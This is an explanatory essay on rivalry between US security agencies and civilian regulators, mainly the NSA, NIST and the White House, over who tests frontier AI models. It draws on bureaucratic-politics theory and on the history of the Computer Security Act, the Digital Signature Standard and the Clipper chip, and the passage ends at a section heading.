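# Rivalry between security agencies and civilian regulators over AI oversight

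## The agencies involved and the theory of bureaucratic politics

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, before or soon after their release. The tests assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing code to exploit them. A government must first decide which part of it should do this testing. In the United States, three bodies competed for the work throughout 2026: the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department; the Commerce Department, a civilian department that deals mainly with business; and the White House.

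This kind of rivalry began long before AI oversight became an issue. Since the 1980s, American security agencies and civilian agencies have disputed who should protect the government's computers, write encryption standards and license exports of technology with military uses. Political scientists explain such disputes with the theory of bureaucratic politics, in which government decisions result from bargaining among agencies and officials with different missions, interests and powers. If the theory is right, the choice of which agency tests AI models largely determines how strict the tests will be. That choice matters much less if presidents make the decisions and agencies only carry them out.

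### What evaluation authority consists of

Evaluation authority is the power to test AI models on a government's behalf. It consists of several powers, which can be divided among different agencies.

Testers first need access to the model. They may get only the access an ordinary customer has, an early version without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, or even the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The level of access matters because a safeguard can hide an ability that a determined attacker would later uncover. Companies can grant access voluntarily or by contract, or a law can compel them to.

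Somebody must then choose the tests. A model that does poorly at breaking into networks might still give useful advice on growing a pathogen, and an agency that tests only for hacking ability will miss the biological risk. Setting the threshold is a separate decision, because a test score does not show how much capability is too much. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the NSA director determines which models' cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

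The remaining powers apply after a model has been tested. Officials can publish the results, share them only with the company and a few other agencies, or classify them. If they classify the results, outside researchers cannot check the work and most of Congress will not see it. A government may also restrict a model by delaying its release, limiting who can use it, refusing to buy it or forbidding its export. The agency that tests models often lacks the power to restrict them. It can then only advise the officials who have that power, and its influence depends on whether they listen.

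Seven American bodies recur in these disputes.

| Body | Where it sits | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Develops measurements and technical standards; its name until 1988 was the National Bureau of Standards |
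| CAISI | NIST | Tests AI models; its name was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and other essential systems |
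| The Pentagon | Headquarters of the Defense Department | Runs the armed forces, and buys and uses AI for them |

The line between "security" and "civilian" agencies is blurry. The NSA both breaks into other countries' systems and defends those of the United States, and these jobs can conflict when its staff find a flaw present in everyone's systems. Commerce, a civilian department, houses both NIST, whose engineers depend on the goodwill of companies, and BIS, whose licensing officers tell companies what they may not sell. It is therefore safer to consider the mission of a particular office, meaning the central task its staff believe they exist to do, than the department it belongs to. Turf, a common term in this literature, means the tasks, budget and decisions that an agency regards as its own.

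### Allison's three models

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the best-known version of the theory to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that experts and newspaper readers alike explain such events using a model of government without noticing it, and that the model determines which questions they ask and where they look for evidence. He developed the argument further in a 1969 journal article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

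In the usual model, the state is one rational actor with a single set of goals, a single list of options and a single estimate of what each option would bring. To explain an action, the analyst asks what goal would have made it sensible, then checks each candidate goal against the details. Allison gives the example of Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two analysts at the RAND Corporation who asked why the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because a probe would not have required the longer-range missiles the Soviets were also installing, which were more expensive and easier to spot.

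Allison's second model treats the state as a set of large organizations, each following routines. No president can personally direct thousands of people, so organizations rely on standard procedures and a limited set of rehearsed plans, from which leaders choose. To explain an event, the analyst identifies the organizations whose work made it up and looks for the routine behind each part. An organization's current output probably comes from a procedure it already used to produce something similar.

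During the missile crisis, for example, Kennedy and several advisers at first leaned towards a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force, however, had a plan ready for a much larger attack, and its manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, so its commander would not promise that a small strike would hit them all. The following week, a closer examination found that moving the missiles would take days, which meant the manuals had helped make the small strike look worse than it was. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

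In the third model, which is the one usually meant by "bureaucratic politics", the actors are individual officials who bargain. An analyst who uses it has to establish several things in turn:

- who takes part, and from what position;
- what each participant wants, which may mix a view of the national interest with the needs of an agency and a personal career;
- what power each one brings, including formal authority, expertise, allies, bargaining skill and a reputation for winning;
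- what procedure, or "action-channel" in Allison's vocabulary, carries the issue, since the procedure settles who has a say and who carries out the decision.

The result is often a compromise that differs from what any participant set out to get. Early in October 1962, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, and the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disagreed about who should fly it. The Air Force wanted a uniformed pilot in case the Soviets shot the plane down. The CIA considered intelligence flights its own responsibility and had better-equipped aircraft. They settled on training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes. Allison used this story to illustrate the model of organizations and routines, but it illustrates bargaining at least as well, and critics later objected that the two models are hard to distinguish.

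Allison compared the three models to ways of watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most spectators would assume that one player was moving the pieces with a plan to win. After several games, a careful spectator might suspect that separate organizations were each moving their own pieces according to fixed rules. Or the moves might suggest that several players were bargaining over shared pieces. For example, a black rook's move might contribute to the loss of a black knight without benefiting the black side, but make the rook the chief guardian of the king's part of the board.

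Suppose a government holds back a new AI model for six weeks. An analyst using the rational-actor model would look for the national purpose that a six-week delay serves. With the organizational model, the analyst might find that the testing agency's usual procedure takes six weeks. With the bargaining model, the analyst might find that security officials asked for three months, trade officials asked for no delay, and both accepted six weeks as a compromise. All three explanations can be partly true.

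### Why agencies want different things

Allison's models do rather little to explain the disagreements that lead to bargaining. Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff in the 1960s, offered one explanation in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that every organization has an essence, the dominant group's view of what missions and capabilities the organization should have. Air Force leaders after the Second World War were mostly bomber pilots, and they cared far more about bombers than about carrying the Army's troops. Officials defend tasks close to the essence and neglect or try to get rid of those far from it. Halperin also observed that career officials often prefer a smaller budget with more control to a larger budget with less.

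Clayton, in *Allison’s Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, quotes Halperin and Allison's 1972 view that an organization's health "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities", and likens it to the realist theory of international relations, in which states put survival first and seek power as a means to it. The comparison explains how sincere people can fight over turf, because staff who believe that the country needs their agency will treat a loss to the agency as a loss to the country. It is limited, however, because agencies answer to a higher authority and states do not.

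In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote that an agency has a sense of mission when its members widely share and endorse one view of its critical task. Such an agency needs less supervision because its staff know what a good day's work looks like, but its other tasks get less attention and fewer of the ablest people. Wilson argued that executives seek autonomy above all, not simply growth, as is commonly thought. By autonomy he meant a domain with few rivals and few people able to give them orders. He described the resulting behaviour almost as a set of rules, under which an agency takes on tasks that nobody else performs, fights anyone who tries to perform its own, avoids work far from its mission, distrusts joint ventures, and stays away from tasks that will make it powerful enemies. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades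 for reasons like these.

Wilson's argument suggests that agencies will want different parts of evaluation authority. A standards body might want to design tests, since measurement is its specialty, but not to ban products, which would turn the companies it works with into opponents. An intelligence agency might want early access to a model and the right to keep its findings secret, but see little point in writing public guidance. If so, dividing the authority between agencies could settle some of the conflict. The parts that both sides consider central, likely including the threshold, would be harder to settle.

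Newer agencies also face a tradeoff between surviving and thriving. Drezner (2000) identified it in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, a study of "missionary" agencies, which governments create to advance an idea. An agency well insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy is more likely to keep its founding idea but has less influence on the rest of it. CAISI seems to be at the less insulated end. It began with the idea of AI safety, sits inside a standards body within a trade department, and has had three names in about three years.

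The shortest statement of the theory is Miles's law: "where you stand depends on where you sit". Rufus Miles acknowledged that the idea was as old as Plato. In the late 1940s, he ran the labor and welfare branch of the federal Bureau of the Budget. One of his examiners, who had persistently criticized a certain agency's spending, accepted a job at that agency. Miles correctly predicted that the examiner would soon defend the spending he had criticized.

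Officials who move to another agency can sincerely change their views, because they read different reports, work with different colleagues and depend on different superiors for promotion. They are also blamed for different mistakes. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital network, Congress will ask why the security agencies did not see it coming. If the government holds back a harmless model and its developer loses customers to foreign competitors, the complaints will go to the Commerce Department. Both mistakes are real, but officials learn to be more afraid of the one their own agency would be blamed for.

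### A worked example

A little arithmetic makes this precise. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and no agency is known to use them.

An agency must decide whether to restrict a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause harm if released. Let *H* be the cost the agency puts on releasing a harmful model, and *D* the cost it puts on delaying a harmless one. If the agency allows the release, its expected cost is *p* × *H*. If it restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the delay turns out to have been a mistake only when the model was harmless. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

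*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the agency's threshold. A security agency that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless delay has *H* = 9 and *D* = 1, so its threshold is 0.1. A trade agency that considers the two mistakes equally bad has *H* = 1 and *D* = 1, so its threshold is 0.5.

Both agencies read the same test report and agree that *p* = 0.3. For the security agency, the expected loss is 2.7 from release and 0.7 from restriction, so it restricts. For the trade agency, the expected loss is 0.3 from release and 0.7 from restriction, so it allows the release. Neither has made an error. They disagree because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently.

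Better testing would resolve the disagreement only sometimes. If new tests lowered *p* to 0.05, both agencies would allow the model, and if they raised it to 0.6, both would restrict it. If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, the agencies will keep disagreeing however carefully they measure it, and the outcome will depend on which agency's threshold applies.

The same dispute could also arise because the agencies have different information. Suppose both have a threshold of 0.5, but the security agency has secret intelligence about how foreign hackers use such models and so puts *p* at 0.6, while the trade agency, without that intelligence, puts it at 0.3. This looks the same from the outside as the earlier dispute but has a different remedy. The security agency can share its intelligence, and the disagreement will end if the trade agency finds the evidence persuasive.

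A security mission does not always produce the lower threshold, either. Military commanders who want to use a model themselves may see delay as a serious loss, which raises *D*. Civilian officials who answer for hospitals or power grids may assign a high value to *H*. The formula shows how different missions could lead agencies to different verdicts, but determining which way a given agency leans requires evidence about that agency.

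### Objections and replies

The theory quickly attracted both supporters and critics. Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that it was misleading about power and dangerous for democracy. "The President chooses most of the important players and sets the rules," he wrote. Presidents appoint and can dismiss agency heads, influence budgets, move tasks between agencies, create new agencies and decide whose advice to hear. An agency head who seems to bargain with the president may actually be guessing what the president wants. And if nobody controlled policy, voters would have no reason to punish anyone for it, so leaders who had made bad decisions could use the theory to avoid blame.

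Krasner also examined Allison's evidence. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was among the least warlike of Kennedy's advisers at the start of the crisis, although the generals under him wanted to attack, so his post did not determine his view. Two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to any department, and outsiders such as Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had no bureaucratic position to defend. Ten days passed between the decision to send a U-2 and the successful flight, but Krasner attributes only five of them to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. Engine failure and bad weather account for the rest.

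He did accept parts of the theory. He wrote that agencies can decide matters when the president's interest and attention are absent. He also found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out decisions than on how they reach them. For example, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, but the ships may never have moved.

Later defenders built on these concessions. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, proposed that the theory applies only under three conditions: a group makes the decision, no single member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. In Hoyt's reading, the missile crisis does not meet these conditions, so Allison had picked a poor case for a reasonable theory. Kennedy missed much of the advisers' debate, ruled out most of the options himself and then announced the blockade to them. Monten and Bennett (2010), in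 *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, reached a compatible result for the Gulf War. Presidents were strongest in crises and when setting the agenda or choosing among options, whereas bureaucratic politics best explained how mid-level career officials behaved and how the options were formulated.

This division of labour seems a sensible starting point for AI. A president is likely to decide whether to punish a prominent company, but usually not which tests to run or what score should count as dangerous. Even a president who takes an interest in those details will be choosing from options that others drew up. Agency missions are therefore likely to show most clearly in the technical details, and less clearly in the decisions that make headlines.

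Another criticism concerns the theory's logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admired Allison's book but found its assumptions hard to pin down. They sorted possible models of policymaking by whether there are one or many decision-makers, whether these share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's model of organizations and his model of bargaining could both fall into the same category. The bargaining model also includes so many influences, down to personality and metabolism, that it can be made to fit almost any outcome. When a defense secretary is a dove, it is unclear whether the theory has failed or whether the man's "baggage" has outweighed the influence of his position.

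Their most useful point here is that Allison did not distinguish between two kinds of conflict. Officials may have different goals, or they may share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, and loud argument is not proof of either. Drawing on earlier work by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, they suggest that the first kind leads to bargaining and the second, at least initially, to attempts at persuasion, because officials have no reason to give something up if they can show the other side that it is mistaken. In the worked example, disagreements about *D* and *H* are of the first kind, and disagreements about *p* are of the second.

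Bendor and Hammond also asked why a president would bargain with subordinates, and found two possible reasons. Subordinates may have supporters outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, who can make trouble for the president. Or they may know things the president does not. The second advantage would rarely look like bargaining, because an official who controls what the president hears can get a favorable decision without asking for it. This is one reason to watch who controls classified test results, even when nobody appears to be arguing about them.

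Allison revised the book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the new edition left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The complaint about looseness is largely correct, and the best answer is probably for anyone who uses the theory to state in advance what it predicts and what would count against it.

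Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the theory and found evidence against it, in a setting where it should have worked well. The US Navy has three rival communities: aviators, submariners and surface ship officers. Its top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of them and has great influence over what the Navy buys. If officials' positions and loyalties matter, the Navy should spend more on aircraft when an aviator holds the top job. Rhodes compared the chief's background with procurement budgets from 1956 to 1988, the tonnage of new ships from 1953 to 1988 and changes in the fleet from 1950 to 1986, allowing for the effect of wars.

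Rhodes did not find the expected pattern. Aircraft's share of the budget fell slowly whoever was in charge. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed in his memoirs to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation, but the figures do not support this. Aircraft received an average of 34.5 percent of procurement money under Zumwalt, 35.5 percent under the three chiefs before him and 31.6 percent under the last of those three, who was an aviator. None of these differences was statistically significant. Oddly, the navy built fewer surface warships under submariners, but it did not build more submarines, so favouritism is not a good explanation. Rhodes concluded that shared ideas about what a navy is for predicted the make-up of the fleet better than the interests of whoever ran it.

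Defenders of the theory can answer that this was a contest inside one organization. Aviators and submariners attend the same academy and belong to the same service, and a common idea of sea power may well have overridden their differences. The NSA and NIST have no comparable shared background. This answer has some merit, but it concedes that an agency's shared beliefs can matter more than its interest in money and turf. The study also warns against trusting participants' accounts, since Zumwalt was presumably sincere but wrong about his own influence.

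### Four predictions and three rivals

Four predictions follow from the theory, and each can be tested against the American record on computer security, encryption, export licensing and AI.

1. Positions follow missions. An observer who knows an agency's central task should be able to say beforehand whether its officials will favour strict thresholds, secrecy or wide publication. Officials who side with the rival agency, as McNamara in effect did in 1962, count against this.
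2. Whoever controls thresholds, access or classification shapes the result. An agency that loses formal authority but keeps one of these levers should still get much of what it wants. It would be evidence to the contrary if a lever changed hands and policy stayed the same, as happened in the Navy's budgets.
3. The outcome is a bargain that nobody proposed. The final arrangement should differ from every participant's opening position. If it matches a plan that the president or one agency held from the start, the prediction has failed.
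4. Losers appeal to Congress, the press or industry. Officials with allies outside the executive branch should use them after a defeat inside it. A defeated agency that complies in silence is evidence against the prediction, or perhaps evidence of a president whom it is afraid to cross.

The claims of bureaucratic politics theory would mean little unless they were compared with competing explanations, and there are three serious ones. The first, from Krasner, is presidential choice. It implies that policy should change when the president changes, or changes his mind, even if the agencies and their missions stay the same.

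The second rival explanation is industry pressure. Companies that build or sell a technology have money, lawyers and allies in Congress, and an agency that appears to win may have done so only because they backed it. If so, outcomes should match what the companies want, whichever agency holds the authority. This explanation is hard to separate from the theory of bureaucratic politics because agencies court companies' support and companies seek out the agencies most likely to help them. Separating the two is even harder when companies disagree with each other.

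The third is a real difference in expertise. Security officials may ask for stricter rules because they have seen attacks that others have not, and civilian officials may resist because they understand better how businesses and researchers use a product and how a restriction would harm them. Mission and expertise usually go together, since people become expert in the work they do every day, so a position that fits an agency's mission is weaker evidence than it seems that the mission produced it. Two kinds of evidence can help distinguish the two influences. The first is what happens after agencies share their information, which should shrink a disagreement about facts but not one about how bad each kind of error would be. The second is what happens when an official changes jobs, as in Miles's example. The budget examiner knew no more about the agency on the day he joined it than he had the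 day before, so new expertise would not explain an immediate change in his position.

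## Who secured civilian government computers, 1984 to 1991

The first long dispute between the NSA and a civilian standards body was about computers that held no official secrets. Civilian departments used them to collect taxes, pay benefits and run other programs. By 1986 the whole federal government was spending more than $15 billion a year on computing, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill of that name. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wrote technical standards for these machines under the Brooks Act of 1965. The NSA protected systems that handled classified information, but no agency clearly led on securing the rest.

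### The NSA director as national manager

President Ronald Reagan tried to fill this gap in September 1984 with the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually called National Security Decision Directive 145 or NSDD-145. Its premise was that foreign intelligence services could tap government computers and telephone lines, and that unclassified facts that were harmless individually might together reveal secrets. The directive therefore covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

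The national security adviser led a steering group, made up mostly of cabinet members, that oversaw the policy. Below it, a committee of 22 officials, 12 of them from defense and intelligence agencies, worked out the details under an assistant secretary of defense. The director of the NSA became "national manager", who could look for weaknesses in government systems, review security budgets each year, and approve all security standards, techniques and equipment, but needed the consent of a department's head before examining its facilities. The Bureau of Standards needed the steering group's approval to issue computer security standards, and its parent, the Commerce Department, had no seat in that group.

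Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in a memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and so removed the Bureau of Standards from the work. The privacy group EPIC quotes the memo in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. If Brooks was right, Reagan made a choice that one of the interested agencies had prepared for him. But officials can overrate their own influence, as Admiral Zumwalt did, so the memo does not settle the point.

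There was a good case for improving the security of civilian government computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in its testimony *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). It had surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only two provided adequate training for staff. Witnesses from the NSA and the Pentagon told Congress that the NSA had the experience to fix these problems.

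However, studies of actual losses pointed to a different threat from the one in the directive. A survey by the American Bar Association and studies by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services both found that the culprits were often employees who used their existing access to commit fraud. Training and internal checks do more to prevent this kind of fraud than protection from foreign eavesdroppers does. The NSA, which intercepts communications, worried about interception, while the inspector general, who audited a department that pays out benefits, worried about theft. Neither was wrong about its own threat, and a theory based on mission would predict roughly this difference.

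### The quarrel over "sensitive" information

In September 1985, an assistant secretary of defense assured a House committee that the directive concerned only information that affected national security. A year later, the White House extended protection to information that could affect "other Federal Government interests" in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986). John Poindexter, the national security adviser, defined these interests to include economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and law enforcement information. The policy also applied to government contractors, but it let each agency's head, not the NSA, decide which of the agency's information was sensitive.

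Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to databases feared that the government would restrict what they could offer. One was Mead Data Central, the owner of Nexis, a searchable archive with a great deal of government material. Its president, Jack Simpson, argued that unclassified facts did not become more dangerous when somebody typed them into a computer. The fear had some basis, since the House committee reported that some federal officials had shown interest in restricting or monitoring use of such services.

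Banks had a separate grievance because the NSA had announced that it would not recertify the Data Encryption Standard after 1988. The Bureau of Standards had issued this method of scrambling data, and banks used it to protect electronic transfers. A security manager at BankAmerica said the decision was already slowing the development of encryption in finance. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to challenge its decisions. Jack Brooks, the congressman who had written the Brooks Act, complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything".

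GAO had by now become more critical. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Milton Socolar testified for the office that the directive gave the military "a degree of control that is worrisome" over civilian information (Socolar, 1987). Labelling a file as sensitive protects it but also makes it harder for legitimate users to reach, and he doubted that a structure run by the Pentagon and the NSA would give enough weight to legitimate users' access. In the terms of the earlier worked example, he expected these agencies to set *D*, the harm from needless restriction, too low. He also thought that a civilian agency might restrict too much, and that the Bureau of Standards would need far more capability to do the job.

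### How Congress moved the authority

Members of the House had been working since 1985 on a bill to give the Bureau of Standards a larger role. At first the bill covered only research and training. After NSDD-145 drew complaints, Brooks's committee broadened it into a civilian alternative to the system the directive had set up. The NSA opposed the bill, and the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), an internal memo, describes the NSA's strategy as "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". The NSA also hoped to have the bill sent to the Armed Services Committee, which was presumably more sympathetic. The bill failed that year because it fell short of the two-thirds vote required under a shortened House procedure.

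The civilian agencies were much less eager to fight. In 1985 the Commerce Department opposed the bill's structure, arguing that the Bureau of Standards already had the necessary mandate. By 1987 Kammer welcomed a new version because it would remove the potential for conflict with the NSA, but he added that the two agencies had worked well together so far. Members of Congress fought harder for the Bureau's authority than its own managers did. Some were also defending their own authority, since committee staff listed affirming the Science Committee's jurisdiction over the Bureau as one aim of the 1986 draft.

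In March 1987, after negotiations with the House committees, Frank Carlucci withdrew the 1986 policy. Carlucci had succeeded Poindexter as national security adviser, so the two men held the same office but took opposite positions within five months, which Miles's law does not easily explain. Growing pressure from Congress and business is the likelier explanation. Presidential choice does not account well for the reversal either, because Reagan was in office throughout. His budget director did send the committee terms on which the administration would support the bill: the NSA's guidelines would be advisory, Commerce could depart from them, and agencies could ask the president to review a standard.

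Congress passed the bill in December 1987, and it became law the following month. Under U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), a security standard for unclassified federal systems went through several steps:

1. The Bureau of Standards drafted it, drawing on the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as the Bureau judged them suitable.
2. The secretary of commerce issued it and decided whether to make it binding.
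3. The president could reject or change it, but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

The NSA kept its authority over classified, intelligence and military command systems. It also gained the right to comment on civilian agencies' security plans and at least one of the 13 seats on a new advisory board. The Act defined "sensitive" broadly, but added that nothing in it allowed agencies to withhold information that the public could already obtain. The result went well beyond the original training bill and gave Commerce the final say, which the NSA had opposed, but it was milder towards the Defense Department than Brooks's version. It looks like the kind of compromise that bureaucratic politics theory predicts, although Congress did much of the bargaining. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that the Information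 Industry Association, which represented database firms, called it "a tremendous step forward".

The bill authorized the Bureau of Standards' new duties but did not itself fund them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that they would cost $4 million to $5 million a year, with about $2 million for management and training and the rest for research. At the $60,000 a year that the CBO allowed for a technical specialist, this would pay for roughly 65 to 85 people. The CBO gave no matching figure for the NSA, whose budget was secret, so the two agencies cannot be compared exactly. The estimate also assumed that the Bureau would get help from the NSA's National Computer Security Center, even though the Bureau had displaced the NSA in this role.

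### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989, Kammer, by then acting director of the renamed NIST, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, signed an agreement on how to carry out the Act. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) presented it as a way to better protect government computers. GAO was less comfortable with it, and in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) explained to a House subcommittee which clauses seemed to return influence to the NSA.

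| Clause | What the agencies agreed | GAO's concern |
|---|---|---|
| I.3 | NIST accepts the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without evaluating them again | NIST may have to give up its own evaluations |
| I.6 | NIST asks for the NSA's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms | The help is acceptable, but no clause describes NIST's own research |
| II.2 | The NSA does research on secure computers, telecommunications, cryptography and ways to identify users | The NSA appears to lead research that Congress gave to NIST |
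| II.5 | On request, the NSA assesses foreign intelligence threats to agencies and contractors and recommends remedies | The overlap with NIST's duty to study weaknesses in civilian systems is unclear |
| III.5 | A working group of six, three from each agency, reviews issues of mutual interest | The group's scope is vague |
| III.7 | The group reviews security techniques before the public sees them, and either agency can appeal | The NSA gets more than the advisory role in the Act |

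The last of these clauses, III.7, mattered most. The Act allowed a president to overrule a standard publicly, with notice to Congress, after Commerce had issued it. Clause III.7 let the NSA's three members object before anyone outside the government knew of a proposal. If the two agencies had not agreed after 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, who could refer it to the president through the National Security Council. Nothing could go ahead until the dispute was resolved, so the NSA could delay a project simply by declining to agree.

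NIST officials read the clause more narrowly. They said it applied only to proposed research in new areas and gave the working group no power to approve standards. They also said the NSA had presented compelling national security reasons for discussing such projects before NIST had spent money on them. Socolar replied that even on this reading, the NSA could delay work that Congress had given to NIST for a long time. He acknowledged that NIST and Commerce might exercise firm control in practice, whatever the memorandum said.

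NIST signed, although Wilson's account of agencies that guard their autonomy would lead one to expect a fight. The NSA's expertise explains its influence here at least as well as its ambition does. Kammer had told Congress in 1987 that the NSA had technical skills that his agency lacked and was unlikely to acquire. NIST also had a small budget for policing computer security, which was not closely related to its core task of measurement.

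The formal division of authority remained in place. In July 1990 a new White House directive set up a separate structure for national security systems, with its own national manager, and NIST offered civilian agencies help with unclassified systems.

### The Digital Signature Standard

The first major test of who led in practice was a standard for digital signatures. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, explains that these signatures show who sent an electronic document and that nobody has altered it, which makes them useful for purchase orders, tax returns and transfers of funds. The signer holds a secret number and publishes a related one. Anyone can use the published number to check a signature, but only the holder of the secret number can create the signature.

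In the method NIST chose, the signer picks a secret number *x* and publishes *y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*, the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by a very large prime number *p*. Calculating *y* from *x* is easy, but working back to *x* from *y* is extremely hard if *p* is large enough. The size of *p* therefore largely determines how safe the signatures are.

NIST's *A Proposed Federal Information Processing Standard for Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (1991) put the signature method out for comment in August 1991. Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA, a well-known existing alternative, wrote in *Who Holds the Keys?* that the proposal should be called the NIST/NSA proposal because the NSA had designed the algorithm. He had an interest in RSA, but he was right about the algorithm's origin. CPSR's *New NIST/NSA Revelations* (1993), a statement by an advocacy group of computer professionals, reported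 that NIST at first did not mention the NSA's role and later conceded it. The group argued from newly released documents that the NSA dominated civilian standard-setting, contrary to the 1987 Act.

The NSA's involvement was not entirely hidden. In June 1991, *NIST announces public-key signature standard* (Bidzos, 1991), a reply from the company that sold RSA, already described the plan as an apparent collaboration between the two agencies. In written answers reprinted by PRIVACY Forum, an online digest, the NSA said that the Act directed NIST to draw on NSA guidelines and coordinate with the agency, and that it knew of no weakness in the standard. This is a fair but incomplete reading of the Act, which also called for NIST to judge the NSA's technical advice. That was harder to do because the NSA had designed the standard and NIST had fewer specialists.

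Critics also objected that the government's method could only sign messages. RSA can encrypt them as well, as the study's appendix, *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard*, notes. Because the NSA reads foreign communications, it had an obvious reason to prefer a standard that did not also spread strong encryption. That motive is inferred from the agency's mission, and the Office of Technology Assessment's staff worked without classified material, so they could not check any secret reasons the NSA may have had. NIST denied rumours of a "trap door", a hidden way to defeat the system.

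Other comments concerned patents and technical strength, according to *NIST Crypto Update* (1994). The draft had fixed *p* at 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits, which several cryptographers considered too short. In response to the criticism, NIST allowed up to 1,024 bits in the final version. It published the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (1994) in May 1994, nearly three years after the proposal, and kept the NSA's basic design.

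GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that national security and law enforcement concerns were driving significant NIST decisions on encryption standards. The NSA had lost its formal authority over unclassified systems in 1988, but its expertise and early involvement in the process were enough to shape the result. By 1998, according to Route Fifty's *NIST eyes signature revision* (1998), NIST officials were saying that most federal computer managers wanted alternatives, such as RSA, to the signature standard they had to use, and the agency was preparing to revise it.

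## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

The Digital Signature Standard left open the harder question of how people should encrypt their messages. The question became urgent in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that scrambled telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It worked with any wired telephone and cost about $1,000, half as much as the secure telephones the FBI was buying, according to *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing that the FBI's director sent to the White House. The government persuaded AT&T to replace DES in the device with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. The chip encrypted calls strongly, but under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold copies of the keys and could decrypt a call with legal authorization.

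### What each agency wanted

The FBI feared losing wiretaps. Investigators wanted to follow conversations as they happened, so even a cipher the government could eventually break would be a problem.

The NSA worried mainly about foreigners using encryption. In *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee*, McConnell (1994), the agency's director, said that its intelligence work depended on understanding foreign communications and that encryption could disrupt this work. The NSA also protected government communications, and for that it wanted good encryption to be cheap and common. Key escrow seemed to offer a way to provide such encryption without disrupting intelligence work.

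The Commerce Department had to consider the people who would use encryption and the companies that would sell it. NIST wrote standards for agencies that held tax and census records, which needed strong protection. Software and computer companies wanted products that would sell abroad, and it was not obvious that a chip with an American government key inside would.

*Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* (1994), by NIST's deputy director, lists the options officials had discussed. They could ask Congress to ban unauthorized encryption, spread an encryption method with a secret trap door, promote voluntary key escrow, or do nothing. Kammer said nobody had seriously considered the trap door. The administration chose voluntary escrow.

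### How the chip worked

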